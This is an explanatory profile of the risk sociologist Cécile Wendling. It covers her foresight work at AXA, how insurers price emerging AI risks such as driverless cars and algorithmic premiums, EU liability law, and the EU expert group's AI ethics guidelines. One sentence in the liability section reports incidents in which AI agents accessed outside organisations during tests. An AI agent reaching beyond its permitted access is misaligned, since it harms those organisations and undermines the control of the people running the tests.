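# Cécile Wendling on AI foresight, insurance and emerging risk

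## Who Cécile Wendling is and how she came to work on AI

Cécile Wendling is a French sociologist of risk and crises. She spent at least seven years at the insurer AXA, first as group head of foresight and later as group head of security strategy, and now runs her own consultancy, Pan-or-amiques. Foresight (in French, *prospective*) is the structured study of several possible futures to decide what to do now. Through her foresight role at AXA, she came to work on driverless cars, the algorithms that set insurance prices and the ethics of AI. She also sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission from 2018 to 2020.

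Insurers have reason to join the debate on AI risk because they must set a price for covering other people's losses before those losses happen. Someone who buys a new machine wants cover on the day of purchase, long before anyone has twenty years of accident statistics, and an insurer that guesses too low loses its own money. AXA therefore had a commercial interest in how often a system would fail, how badly, and who would have to compensate the victim. Part of Wendling's job was to raise these questions early.

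### From European crisis management to AXA

She first studied disasters. She took a master's degree at the business school ESCP Europe, a research master's at Sciences Po in Paris and a doctorate in political and social sciences at the European University Institute in Florence, according to the author's note in Wendling's *The Comprehensive Approach to Civil-Military Crisis Management*. She also worked as a consultant for McKinsey, KPMG and CM International. She was a visiting fellow at the Centre de sociologie des organisations (CSO), a research centre of Sciences Po and the French national research council, and is still an associate researcher there.

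None of her biographies gives the title of her thesis, but it was very probably about how the European Union developed its own structures for managing emergencies, since that is the subject of the work she published in the following years. In *The development of European Union emergency and crisis management structures*, Wendling (2012) traced the development of a civil protection mechanism and a 2005 arrangement for coordination between governments during a crisis, and looked for the constraints and opportunities that led to each.

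In *Assurance et nouvelles technologies*, a talk at the École de Paris du management, Wendling (2017) recalled that after her doctorate she worked at the French defence ministry while officials were drafting a White Paper on defence and security. The White Paper concluded that France lacked anticipation and strategic thinking about coming risks. IRSEM, the research institute of the École militaire, then recruited her.

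At IRSEM she wrote a study of the "comprehensive approach", the idea that soldiers, civilian agencies, international organisations and local authorities should coordinate their work in crises such as the one in Afghanistan. Wendling found many organisations using the term, no single definition of it, and very little academic work on what happened in practice. She described the dilemmas, including the clash between the neutrality of humanitarian workers and the armed commitment of states, and the likely consequences for NATO and the European Union. The cover of the French edition, *L'approche globale dans la gestion civilo-militaire des crises* (Wendling, 2010), describes the study as an "analyse critique et prospective" of the concept, using the French word for foresight, her later field.

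Wendling turned to foresight proper after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. She and Olivier Borraz of the CSO carried out a study to understand and anticipate the possibility of a similar accident in France. France had never had an accident on that scale, so they could not rely on past cases alone. Wendling says this work drew her more and more towards foresight on risk and security. She described the study's aim but not its results, and hers is the only account of it found so far.

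Hugues de Jouvenel then invited her to join Futuribles, a foresight centre in Paris, where she worked for ministries and large companies. One of the companies was AXA. She assisted its AXA 2030 programme for two years, and AXA then hired her as head of foresight. In May 2017 she said that she had joined AXA three years earlier, so she was hired in about 2014 and worked on AXA 2030 from roughly 2012 to 2014.

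### Her posts at AXA and since

AXA first placed the job in its Data Innovation Lab, a unit devoted to artificial intelligence. After a year it moved Wendling to the strategy department because, she said, people had realised that data would concern the whole company. In 2017 she described her field as new technologies, social and political upheavals, and the place of foresight in the company and in society. For part of this work she formed a team of five, the Foresight Squad, which reported to no department.

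By about 2019 AI was a large part of her job. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Cécile WENDLING*, a speaker's biography from her time on the Commission's expert group, lists the future of artificial intelligence and the ethics of algorithms first among her subjects, ahead of blockchain, trust, work and driverless cars. It also names her as a board member of Impact AI, a French association for responsible AI, and credits her with a report on big data in risk and crisis management for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation.

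According to Eurosima's *Olivier DESBIEY*, Desbiey has been AXA's head of foresight since 2020, so Wendling left that post in 2020 at the latest. The OECD's *Cécile Wendling* gives her title as Group Head of Security Strategy, Threat Anticipation and Research for a panel on 18 October 2021, where she was due to speak about governments' capacity to work towards desirable futures. An undated profile, Polytechnique Insights' *Cécile Wendling*, gives her title as Director of Security Strategy and Security Awareness. It also lists her as a member of the advisory board of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and of Agora 41, a think tank of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. Her scenarios of attacks that use or target AI are part of her security work.

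By March 2024 she was running Pan-or-amiques, so she left AXA sometime in the two and a half years after that panel. *Cécile Wendling*, a profile by the School of International Futures, describes her as managing director of Pan-or-amiques and a former head of both foresight and security strategy at AXA. She teaches foresight methods and the sociology of risk, among other subjects, and takes part in NATO crisis exercises as a civilian expert.

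The most recent evidence comes from Futuribles, her former employer. Its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (June 2026) names her as head of Pan-or-amiques, associate researcher at the CSO and member of Futuribles' scientific council. Her Futuribles author page, *WENDLING Cécile*, listed the same posts in July 2026 and described her expertise as anticipating risks and crises. She wrote four short pieces for Futuribles in 2025. Only one has AI in its title, a note of 18 June on the exhibition "Le monde selon l'IA" ("The world according to AI"). Another reviews the European Commission's 2025 foresight report.

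### What there is to read

The record of Wendling's views on AI is small and partly in French. The longest item by far is her 2017 talk, which fills about ten pages with the discussion that followed. Élisabeth Bourguinat wrote it up for the École de Paris, so the wording is partly hers. Wendling also moves between "I" and "we at AXA", so it is not always clear whether a sentence is her opinion or the company's position. The talk is also old, and the AI she had in mind scored drivers through their phones, looked for forged prescriptions and answered customers' simple questions about their contracts.

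The rest consists of short interviews, scenarios she wrote with others, and official documents of groups she belonged to. The official documents need the most care, because a text negotiated by dozens of members shows what they could all accept. Without minutes or an interview, nobody can tell which sentences came from one member.

### Foresight and forecasting

People often call Wendling a forecaster, and in the loose sense she is one. In the strict sense, a forecaster predicts a specific outcome that can later be checked, for example that French roads will have fifteen million electric cars in 2035, give or take three million.

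A foresight specialist given the same question would write several scenarios, each a short, dated account of one possible future. In one, batteries become cheap and the electricity grid meets demand. In another, a trade conflict cuts off the supply of minerals. In a third, city dwellers stop owning cars. The specialist then takes a decision that somebody faces now, such as whether a chain of garages should retrain its mechanics, and tests it in each scenario. A plan that works tolerably in all of them may be better than one that works brilliantly in only one. The specialist can assign probabilities to the scenarios but doesn't have to.

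Futuribles sums up the method in two questions: what can happen, and what can we do? Its analysts build scenarios from long-run trends, major uncertainties, emerging phenomena and the likely actions of the people and organisations involved.

A forecaster who is regularly wrong gets found out, but scenarios are harder to judge because they aren't predictions. One can ask afterwards whether the scenarios left out what happened, or whether they helped somebody make a better decision, but both are hard to measure. The difficulty is greater inside a company. Wendling said that people in her profession take up subjects that are not yet topical, that frighten their colleagues, and for which they have no figures on future profit.

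### How an insurer sets a price

Wendling described the traditional insurance business as resting entirely on statistics and the law of large numbers.

Suppose 10,000 households want insurance against burst pipes. Over the past five years, a similar group has made an average of 200 claims a year, at €3,000 each. The yearly chance of a claim is therefore 200 / 10,000, or 2%, and the expected loss per household is 0.02 × €3,000 = €60. The insurer adds perhaps €15 for its costs, reserves and profit, and charges €75. Under this arrangement, called risk pooling, all the households pay premiums to cover the few that make claims, and most get nothing back.

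The arrangement is safe because of the law of large numbers: the average loss per customer becomes steadier as the number of independent customers grows. With 10,000 households, the number of claims typically differs from the expected 200 by about 14 (the standard deviation, √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)), or 7%. With 100 households, the insurer expects two claims, and the typical deviation is 1.4, or 70%. This depends on the losses being independent. Pipes in different houses burst at different times, but a river floods the whole street at once, so adding customers on that street increases the insurer's bill without making the average loss steadier.

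Suppose the same households want to insure a domestic robot that came on the market last year. A hundred are in use and none has caused any damage, so the arithmetic that gave €60 now gives a price of zero, which is plainly wrong. Even if the true chance of an accident were 3% a year, a hundred robots would get through a year without one about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100), so the clean record doesn't rule out a risk that high. Nobody knows what an accident would cost either, because none has happened yet. If it costs €3,000, a 3% risk comes to €90 per household. If it costs €300,000, the same risk comes to €9,000. An insurer may go bankrupt if it charges €90, but will probably find no customers if it charges €9,000.

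This is a question of insurability, meaning whether an insurer can price and pool a risk, and cover it at a premium that people will pay and that keeps the insurer in business. An emerging risk is one that is new or changing, with little or no record of past losses. Foresight can help an insurer work out which accidents are conceivable, who would be involved and which data to start collecting, though it cannot supply the missing 3% or the missing €300,000. That help is the practical reason for employing someone like Wendling.

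A good loss record creates a different problem. Suppose it shows that half of the 10,000 households have old pipes and a 3% chance of a claim, while the other half have new pipes and a 1% chance. Their expected losses are €90 and €30. Charging the two groups different premiums is called segmentation. If a competitor does this and the first insurer keeps a single price, the households with new pipes will leave for the cheaper offer. The 5,000 that stay cost an average of €90 each and, leaving overheads aside, pay €60, so the insurer loses €150,000 a year. High-risk customers of other insurers will also switch to it because its price does not reflect their risk. This is called adverse selection. Wendling warned that an insurer that alone gave up a variable it considered unethical could end up with the "bad" customers whom the others did not want, and eventually leave the market.

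Customers can also do the sorting themselves. Wendling cited Teambrella, an application that lets, for example, ten careful drivers pool their money and avoid sharing costs with bad drivers. But ten people are too few to rely on the law of large numbers. If each has an expected loss of €30 a year, a single claim of €3,000 costs every member €300, or ten years of expected losses at once. Large insurers therefore often cover the losses that are too big for such groups.

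All of this assumes that the insurer knows which losses it will have to pay, which depends on liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. If a car hits a cyclist because the driver braked too late, the driver's insurer normally pays, but if the brakes failed because of a factory defect, the manufacturer and its insurer may have to pay for the same injuries instead. Where the law does not yet make clear which insurer must pay, neither knows which accidents to include in its own loss record.

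## Can AI be insured? The driverless car and the algorithmic premium

In her talk of 17 May 2017, Wendling discussed two ways AI affects insurers. They may have to cover the damage an AI system causes, and they may use AI to set their customers' premiums. Her main example of damage caused by AI was the driverless car, which was also the first subject her foresight team studied.

### The Foresight Squad

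When Wendling joined AXA and began working on driverless cars, many colleagues considered the subject science fiction and expected nothing significant for about twenty years. She responded by forming the Foresight Squad with colleagues from AXA's research fund and its emerging risks department, among others. They named it after the special forces who go first into difficult terrain. Because the squad was independent, it could choose its own subjects and start work on them before any department head considered them urgent.

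The squad began with about a hundred interviews on insuring driverless vehicles. Wendling did not say whom it interviewed or what it concluded. Some time after the squad delivered its report, AXA's motor insurance department asked it for help because a large carmaker had proposed a partnership on the subject. The proposal is evidence of demand, but not of the study's quality.

The squad spent four to nine months on each subject and ended with a workshop. Wendling said the participants were usually not very happy to be there. The squad and participants picked three concepts to explore, which AXA then tested in pilots. After studying smart cities, for example, the squad was about to start experiments in the United Kingdom, Mexico City and Singapore.

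Wendling had expected the success of the car study to make the next ones easier, but she had to fight again each time because the subject was new and the people were different and had other priorities. She called foresight a combat sport, as the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had said of sociology. Pilot projects helped most because they made a subject credible, but a dedicated team would then take over that subject and the squad would have to start again with another.

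### Insuring a car that drives itself

Wendling argued that all the great innovations in history led to new forms of insurance and could not have developed without them. In her example, sailors explored the world because they could insure their ships. She offered no further evidence, and the claim is too strong, since merchants traded by sea long before anyone sold marine insurance. More plausibly, insurance helped shipping grow, because a merchant who can survive the loss of one ship will send out more.

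The argument is stronger for cars, because drivers must have liability insurance. In a country that keeps this requirement for driverless cars, insurers could keep them off the road by refusing to cover them.

To offer that cover, insurers need a record of past losses, and in 2017 they knew very little about how driverless vehicles might malfunction. They can build a record by insuring a few vehicles early and studying what happens. In October 2018, AXA (2018) announced a three-year partnership with Navya, a French maker of driverless vehicles. AXA would insure Navya's manufacturing business, design cover for the companies operating its vehicles, and learn about the risks from shared data. As an example of an accident that old statistics might miss, AXA described a driverless vehicle braking faster in an emergency than a human would and being hit by the car behind. AXA did not say whether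 the squad's study had contributed to the deal.

In March 2020 AXA XL, the group's division for large corporate risks, launched a policy for companies that develop or use autonomous vehicles. Intelligent Insurer's *AXA XL launches single customisable policy for autonomous vehicles* (2020) lists its core cover as third-party liability, damage to the insured property and vehicle theft. The division had worked with Oxbotica, a developer of autonomous systems, since 2016. But AXA did not buy the XL business until 2018, so that experience began outside the company where Wendling worked.

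The American driverless taxi company Waymo has since built the kind of record that was missing in 2017. Waymo (2023) reported that a first study, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, found no injury claims over 3.8 million miles without a human at the wheel. According to Waymo (2024), a second study, covering 25.3 million miles, found that its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The human baseline came from Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims for Waymo's cars.

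If two injury claims are 8% of the human figure, human drivers would have had about 25 over the same distance, or one per million miles. But two claims are a small sample for setting a price. If claims are independent random events, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over that distance runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. The top of this range is less than a third of the human figure, so an insurer can be confident that these cars cause fewer injury claims than human drivers do. But the top is also thirty times the bottom, so the insurer still doesn't know what to charge. The results also come from one company's cars in four American cities, and the company published them itself.

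More miles would narrow the range, but claims from driverless cars may not be independent. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, whereas the cars in a fleet may all run the same software, so a bad update could cause the same error in all of them at once. In *L'impact de l'essor de la voiture autonome sur le secteur des assurances*, a master's thesis in law at the University of Liège, Thomas (2026) concludes that such a concentrated risk is hard to pool.

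This adds to the second obstacle on Wendling's list, fleets replacing individually owned cars. Motor insurance had been based on people buying and insuring their own cars. She expected most people to use driverless cars without owning them, so an insurer would cover a whole fleet, along with its interactions with roads and other vehicles. Waymo's taxis and AXA's cover for operators fit that expectation. Thomas expects private owners to stop buying separate insurance too, because carmakers will include it in the price of the car.

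Wendling also thought AI would blur the lines between property and accident insurance, health insurance and life insurance. In one of her examples, a building worker who uses robotic arms to lift loads takes them home one evening to help a friend move house. They malfunction and he gets hurt. She asked whether this would be a private accident or a work accident, and whether it would fall under the cover for the equipment or his health cover. She also asked whether people would drink more once they no longer had to drive home, and whether life insurers would then have to revise their mortality tables. She left these questions open and gave no estimates.

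### Who pays after a crash

Her remaining obstacle was determining who is at fault when a driverless car malfunctions: the carmaker, the software developer, or the city that installed the road sensors. In 2017 the European Commission was consulting insurers about liability for robots. The EU has since answered part of the question in its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

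The new rules define software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian because its vision software is defective, she can claim full compensation from the carmaker or from any other company that supplied the software. Whichever pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, but the defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

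The city's position is less clear. Under the European Union directive, it could be liable for its sensors if they count as a component that the carmaker has agreed to connect to the car. Otherwise the pedestrian would need another legal basis for a claim against the city. But the carmaker cannot reduce what it owes her for a defective car by showing that the city also made a mistake. The rules therefore help the victim more than the insurers, who may still have to argue over their shares and must each allow for the possibility of paying the whole claim.

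Many losses also fall outside the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for its user) under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

The directive takes effect through national laws, but in June 2026 only Hungary had finished transposing it, and France was one of thirteen countries with no significant progress, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. The national rules will also differ. Faegre Drinker found that the Finnish and Swedish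 drafts omit the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, which may make claims easier there. An insurer covering the same car across Europe will have to account for these differences. It must also track software updates, because Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have allowed courts to presume a causal link in certain claims over damage by AI systems, and to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Two months later, the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted by a large majority not to challenge the withdrawal in court, Bertuzzi (2025)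 reported in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*.

The argument resumed in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents in which AI agents reportedly accessed outside organisations during tests. The revised Product Liability Directive may not make manufacturers liable in such cases, because they are exempt if they prove that they had neither marketed the product nor put it into service.

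### Excluding AI or insuring it

Insurers have often covered businesses' use of AI without deciding to, because an ordinary liability policy that doesn't mention AI may cover damage that AI causes. In January 2026 a unit of the analytics company Verisk released standard clauses that remove some of this "silent" cover, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. Insurers can use them to exclude injury, property damage or harms such as defamation when these arise from generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The insurer Berkley had already introduced a much broader exclusion for some policies, including those that protect company directors.

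In July, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that more insurers were asking American state regulators for permission to use the Verisk clauses, but nobody yet knew how many would adopt them. It cited a study by the broker Gallagher that found AI-related lawsuits had risen by 978% between 2021 and 2025. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients hadn't checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

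Some insurers are selling AI cover separately. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. Rosanes (2026) explains in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* that it is meant for cases that standard cyber and general liability policies don't cover. Wendling was therefore right to expect AI to cause trouble at the boundaries between types of insurance, although here the boundaries are between kinds of business cover rather than between property, health and life.

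The evidence is weaker for her claim that innovations need insurance before they can spread. The insurance specialist Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that businesses have adopted AI widely although most have not bought AI-specific policies. However, "silent cover", where existing policies cover AI risks without mentioning them, may have helped adoption. The exclusions will therefore better test whether businesses are willing to use AI without insurance.

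The exclusions also raise an objection to relying on insurers to make AI safer, because an insurer that is worried about an AI agent can exclude it. The agent stays in use, and the client or the victim bears the loss. A client who doesn't know about the exclusion has no new reason to be careful. Kenneally told Hinton that insurers were writing AI out of policies faster than they were writing it in. Her company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has an interest in saying so, but the spread of exclusions supports her claim.

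Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard clauses, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions insurers might stop insuring a risk altogether. Once the general policy excludes AI, a specialist can offer to cover it if the client takes precautions. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every AI agent that a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would then have a financial reason to prevent accidents, because it would pay for them.

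Prevention of this kind is normal in industrial insurance. When an audience member asked whether AXA was bringing such methods to individual customers, Wendling said it was, and that its work on driverless cars had drawn heavily on aviation's experience with automated landings. But an insurer has this incentive to prevent losses only if it keeps the risk. Harbor had only just raised $10 million in October 2026, so it is too early to know whether its approach reduces losses.

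### Premiums set by algorithm

Insurers were also beginning to use AI on their own customers. In December 2016 Wendling said insurance was moving from historical statistics to real-time analysis, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AXA's Cécile Wendling predicts the transformation of re/insurance* (2016). In the 2017 talk she gave the example of AXA Drive, a phone app that scored how people accelerated, braked and took corners. She said no insurer yet used such scores to penalise customers, though some rewarded good drivers with cinema tickets or pizzas. AXA did not have enough experience with the app to link its scores to accidents.

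Wendling worried that humans were less and less able to supervise machine-learning models, because there was too much data for people to analyse and the models could change the list of variables they used. Yet an insurer should in principle be able to explain its prices. Citing studies she did not name, she said that customers more or less accept that a human agent's mood may affect their premium, but are much more reluctant to accept a robot that charges them €38.27 a month for a risk when their neighbour pays €25.12. AXA's research fund had created a university chair to study how people react to decisions made through such interfaces.

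A model can also discriminate without anyone intending it. Wendling warned that an insurer could discriminate by gender through the colour of a car or the products a customer buys. In an invented example, men cost a car insurer €500 a year on average and women €400, and colour has no effect on accidents. Men own 80% of the red cars and 30% of the grey ones. The average cost is then €480 for a red car (0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 400) and €430 for a grey one (0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 400). An insurer whose model uses the colour but not the driver's sex will charge €50 more for red cars. Most of those who pay extra are men, but women with red cars pay it too.

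An insurer that noticed this could drop the variable, but doing so alone would expose it to the adverse selection that Wendling warned of. Another example with invented figures shows how the losses could build up from year to year. Three insurers each have 5,000 low-risk drivers, who cost €300 a year, and 5,000 high-risk drivers, who cost €700. All three use a variable that separates the groups, and they charge each group its cost. One insurer then decides the variable is unethical and charges everyone €500. In the first year, 3,000 of its low-risk drivers leave for a cheaper offer, and 2,000 high-risk drivers join from its competitors. In the second year, it raises its price to cover the previous year's average cost, and the remaining low-risk drivers leave.

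| Insurer without the variable | Low-risk drivers | High-risk drivers | Premium | Total premiums | Total claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone moves | 5,000 | 5,000 | €500 | €5.0m | €5.0m | €0 |
| First year | 2,000 | 7,000 | €500 | €4.5m | €5.5m | −€1.0m |
| Second year | 0 | 7,000 | €611 | €4.28m | €4.9m | −€0.62m |
| Third year | 0 | 7,000 | €700 | €4.9m | €4.9m | €0 |

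By the third year, the insurer has lost €1.62 million and has no low-risk customers left. Its high-risk customers pay €700, the same as if it had kept the variable. Real customers may switch more slowly, and an insurer loses little by dropping a variable that predicts little. But if all three insurers had dropped the variable together, each could have charged everyone €500 and broken even. The low-risk drivers would have paid €200 more than before because no insurer would have offered them a lower price.

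This is why Wendling wanted good practice to become a shared professional standard, or even an obligation for every insurer. She said AXA was convinced that insurers should pool risks and not use segmentation to exclude the least attractive customers. AXA was rewriting its code of conduct to reflect this.

Europe already had one rule of this kind. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice has required insurers to offer men and women the same premiums on new contracts since December 2012. Because the rule applies to every insurer, none loses customers to a competitor by obeying it. But as with the red cars, a ban on one variable may achieve little if a model can use others in its place. The EU's later AI Act has specific rules for AI used to price life and health insurance, but not car insurance. In 2017 Wendling said that insurers needed an "ethical compass", and she looked for one in the work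 of the European Parliament, the EU's data protection supervisor and the engineers' association IEEE.

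## The European expert group and its ethics guidelines

A year after Wendling said that insurers needed an ethical compass, the European Commission appointed her to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which was to write ethics guidelines for AI and recommend policies and investments. The group had 52 members, whom the Commission picked through an open selection in spring 2018, according to Sabine Köszegi, a member from the university TU Wien. Some came from companies such as Google, Bosch and Bayer, others from universities or from organisations such as BEUC, which represents consumers. Wendling, then AXA's head of foresight, was the only one from an insurance company on the membership list of December 2018.

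### Wendling's part in the group

The surviving papers show that Wendling was a member and went to meetings, but little else. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list her as present in Brussels on 27 June 2018. They summarise the members' questions without names, so it is unclear which, if any, were hers.

By October the members had split into sub-groups, each with two rapporteurs who led the drafting. The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), a set of slides from a meeting in Helsinki, gives the rapporteurs' first names, and Cécile is not among them. The "Cécilia" who helped lead two sub-groups was almost certainly Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE. DIGITALEUROPE (2019) later described her as co-rapporteur of the chapter on regulation. In November the Commission told every member to join the core writing teams of two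 sub-groups, so Wendling probably helped write two parts of the group's work, but no list found so far shows which.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) set out four cases on which the group would test the guidelines: healthcare, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling by the police. The group chose these from suggestions by all its members and by the European AI Alliance, a large online forum, so the passage may not be Wendling's, even though she had been speaking about two of the cases for years.

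Other people also had reasons to put insurers on the list. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) reports that participants warned health data could have a "devastating effect" in the wrong hands, such as those of an insurance company. The draft also carried a notice that it did not prejudice individual members' positions on specific points, so it can't be taken as evidence of Wendling's own views.

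Her public statements from the time are short. In the AXA Research Fund's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), she complained that the debate had become polarised between people who expected AI to solve all of society's problems and people with an "apocalyptic" vision, in which it threatens human autonomy. She wanted a more "holistic" discussion, but didn't commit to any particular rule there.

She was more specific about her subjects than about her conclusions. In *Cecile Wendling*, its announcement of a 2018 data ethics talk in Denmark, Dansk IT wrote that she would describe the problems AXA had met and the solutions it had reached so far in its work on "ethical algorithms" for insuring smart cars and connected devices. It added that she had identified data privacy as a key issue for the future of insurance. She sat on the board of Impact AI, an association that brings AXA together with other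 companies, consultancies and schools.

### The guidelines of April 2019

The group published its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on the draft. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out three components of trustworthy AI. The AI should be lawful, complying with all applicable laws. It should be ethical, because a system can obey the law and still treat people badly. It should also be robust, both technically and in its social environment, because a system built with good intentions can cause harm by failing.

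According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the ethical part is based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its decisions. The group dropped a fifth principle, "do good", from the draft and reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven, partly by merging them.

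The requirements turn the principles into things an organisation can check. The final guidelines did not include the promised insurance case, but an example would be a health insurer that uses an algorithm to set each customer's premium from their age, postcode, past claims and daily step count, as recorded by their phone.

| Requirement | What the health insurer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Tell customers that an algorithm sets the price, and give an employee the power to overrule it |
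| Technical robustness and safety | Compare predicted costs with actual claims, and keep a simpler tariff ready in case the phone data fail |
| Privacy and data governance | Make sure it has a legal basis for using the data, limit who can see them, and check their quality |
| Transparency | Tell customers which factors raised their premium, and keep records that allow it to reconstruct the price |
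| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Test whether the algorithm overcharges some groups, such as wheelchair users, whose phones count few steps |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Find out whether customers avoid the doctor to keep their premiums down, and limit the energy the system uses |
| Accountability | Make a named person responsible, allow audits, and refund customers whom it has overcharged |

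The insurer has some choice over human oversight. An employee could approve every premium ("human-in-the-loop") or monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong ("human-on-the-loop"). Managers could also keep the power to decide whether and when to use the algorithm ("human-in-command"). With a million customers, approving every premium would be expensive, and employees who approve thousands of prices a day may stop reading them.

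Fairness is harder, because the insurer must first decide what it means. Suppose wheelchair users and other customers of the same age both cost an average of €900 a year in claims, but the algorithm treats a low step count as a sign of poor health and charges wheelchair users €1,100. The insurer could find and correct the €200 error by comparing premiums with claims.

Suppose that 10% of customers have a chronic illness and cost €3,000 a year, while the others cost €1,000. The insurer can charge each group its own cost, or charge everyone the average of €1,200 (0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 1,000). Separate prices are fair in that nobody pays for anyone else's higher risk, while a single price is fair in that nobody pays more for being ill. The guidelines prohibit "unfair bias" but do not settle which of these pricing methods is unfair.

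In its *Response to the consultation on draft guidelines for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)*, Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, argued that any reading of fairness should respect risk-based pricing. It also objected to a passage on citizen scoring in the expert group's draft, which said that people should ideally be able to opt out of being scored. The federation did not want this to cover insurers' risk ratings, because customers with above-average risks would opt out.

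The problem that Insurance Europe called moral hazard is closer to adverse selection. If the insurer in the example offers €1,200 to anyone who refuses a rating, only customers with a chronic illness will refuse, and the insurer will have to raise that price to €3,000, so the opt-out will no longer help anyone. The objection is sound for a voluntary opt-out at a single insurer, but weaker against a law that bans every insurer from using a factor. Such a law is closer to the shared standard that Wendling had called for in 2017.

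Insurance Europe also resisted full transparency, citing trade secrets and the need to hide fraud detection methods from fraudsters. It accepted that companies should be able to identify the main factors behind a decision, but thought it might be too burdensome to explain the causes in terms a layperson could understand. Without such an explanation, many customers would be unable to contest a price. A wheelchair user, for example, has to know that her step count raised her premium before she can point out the mistake. She does not need the whole formula, so an insurer could give her a useful explanation and still keep most of its secrets.

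These were the federation's views, and there is no evidence that Wendling argued for them in the group.

### Recommendations and a checklist

In June 2019 the group presented its second main work, 33 policy and investment recommendations intended to make AI in Europe more competitive, sustainable and inclusive. They covered subjects such as research, data, skills, funding and regulation. The Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year so that organisations could try out the guidelines.

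The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and included a survey and in-depth interviews. In July 2020 the group used the results to publish the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a set of questions that developers and users of AI can answer about their own systems. Because the list is a self-assessment, an insurer faces no penalty for answering too favourably.

The group's last document applied its recommendations to three areas, which the European Commission lists as the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing and the internet of things. The group ended its work that month without publishing the insurance case it had promised in 2018.

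Companies could still use the general list, and AXA's present rules closely resemble it. AXA's page *Responsible Usage of Artificial Intelligence* lists principles on robustness, fairness, transparency, human agency and accountability, privacy, and sustainability, which correspond to most of the seven requirements. It also describes a "Fairness Compass", a tool that helps AXA's staff choose a measure of fairness, which the guidelines leave open. The page is the company's own description. It doesn't mention Wendling or show how well the rules work.

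### The dispute over red lines

The best-known criticism of the guidelines came from a member of the expert group, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In April 2019 he published an article in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* titled "Ethics washing made in Europe". He called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, and argued that industry was using ethical debates to delay binding laws. By his count, only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists.

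Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These uses included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Metzinger wrote that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and other members then insisted on removing "red lines" as well.

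The group's papers support part of this account. The Helsinki slides of October 2018 list "Red Lines" as one of four planned chapters, with "Thomas & Urs" as rapporteurs. Two months later, the draft had no such chapter but had a section called "Critical concerns raised by AI". There the High-Level Expert Group on AI admitted that its members had not agreed on how serious these concerns were, and said it might shorten the list. The final guidelines kept a list of concerns but did not prohibit any of the uses on it.

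The group softened the text, but the papers do not show who was responsible. Bergmann, who helped draft the red lines, worked for a company, and some academics may have opposed them. There is no record of Wendling's position.

Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, gave the final membership as 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. Industry had the largest share, at 46%, but not a majority. In a group that tries to reach agreement, though, 23 members can stop a prohibition they dislike without a majority.

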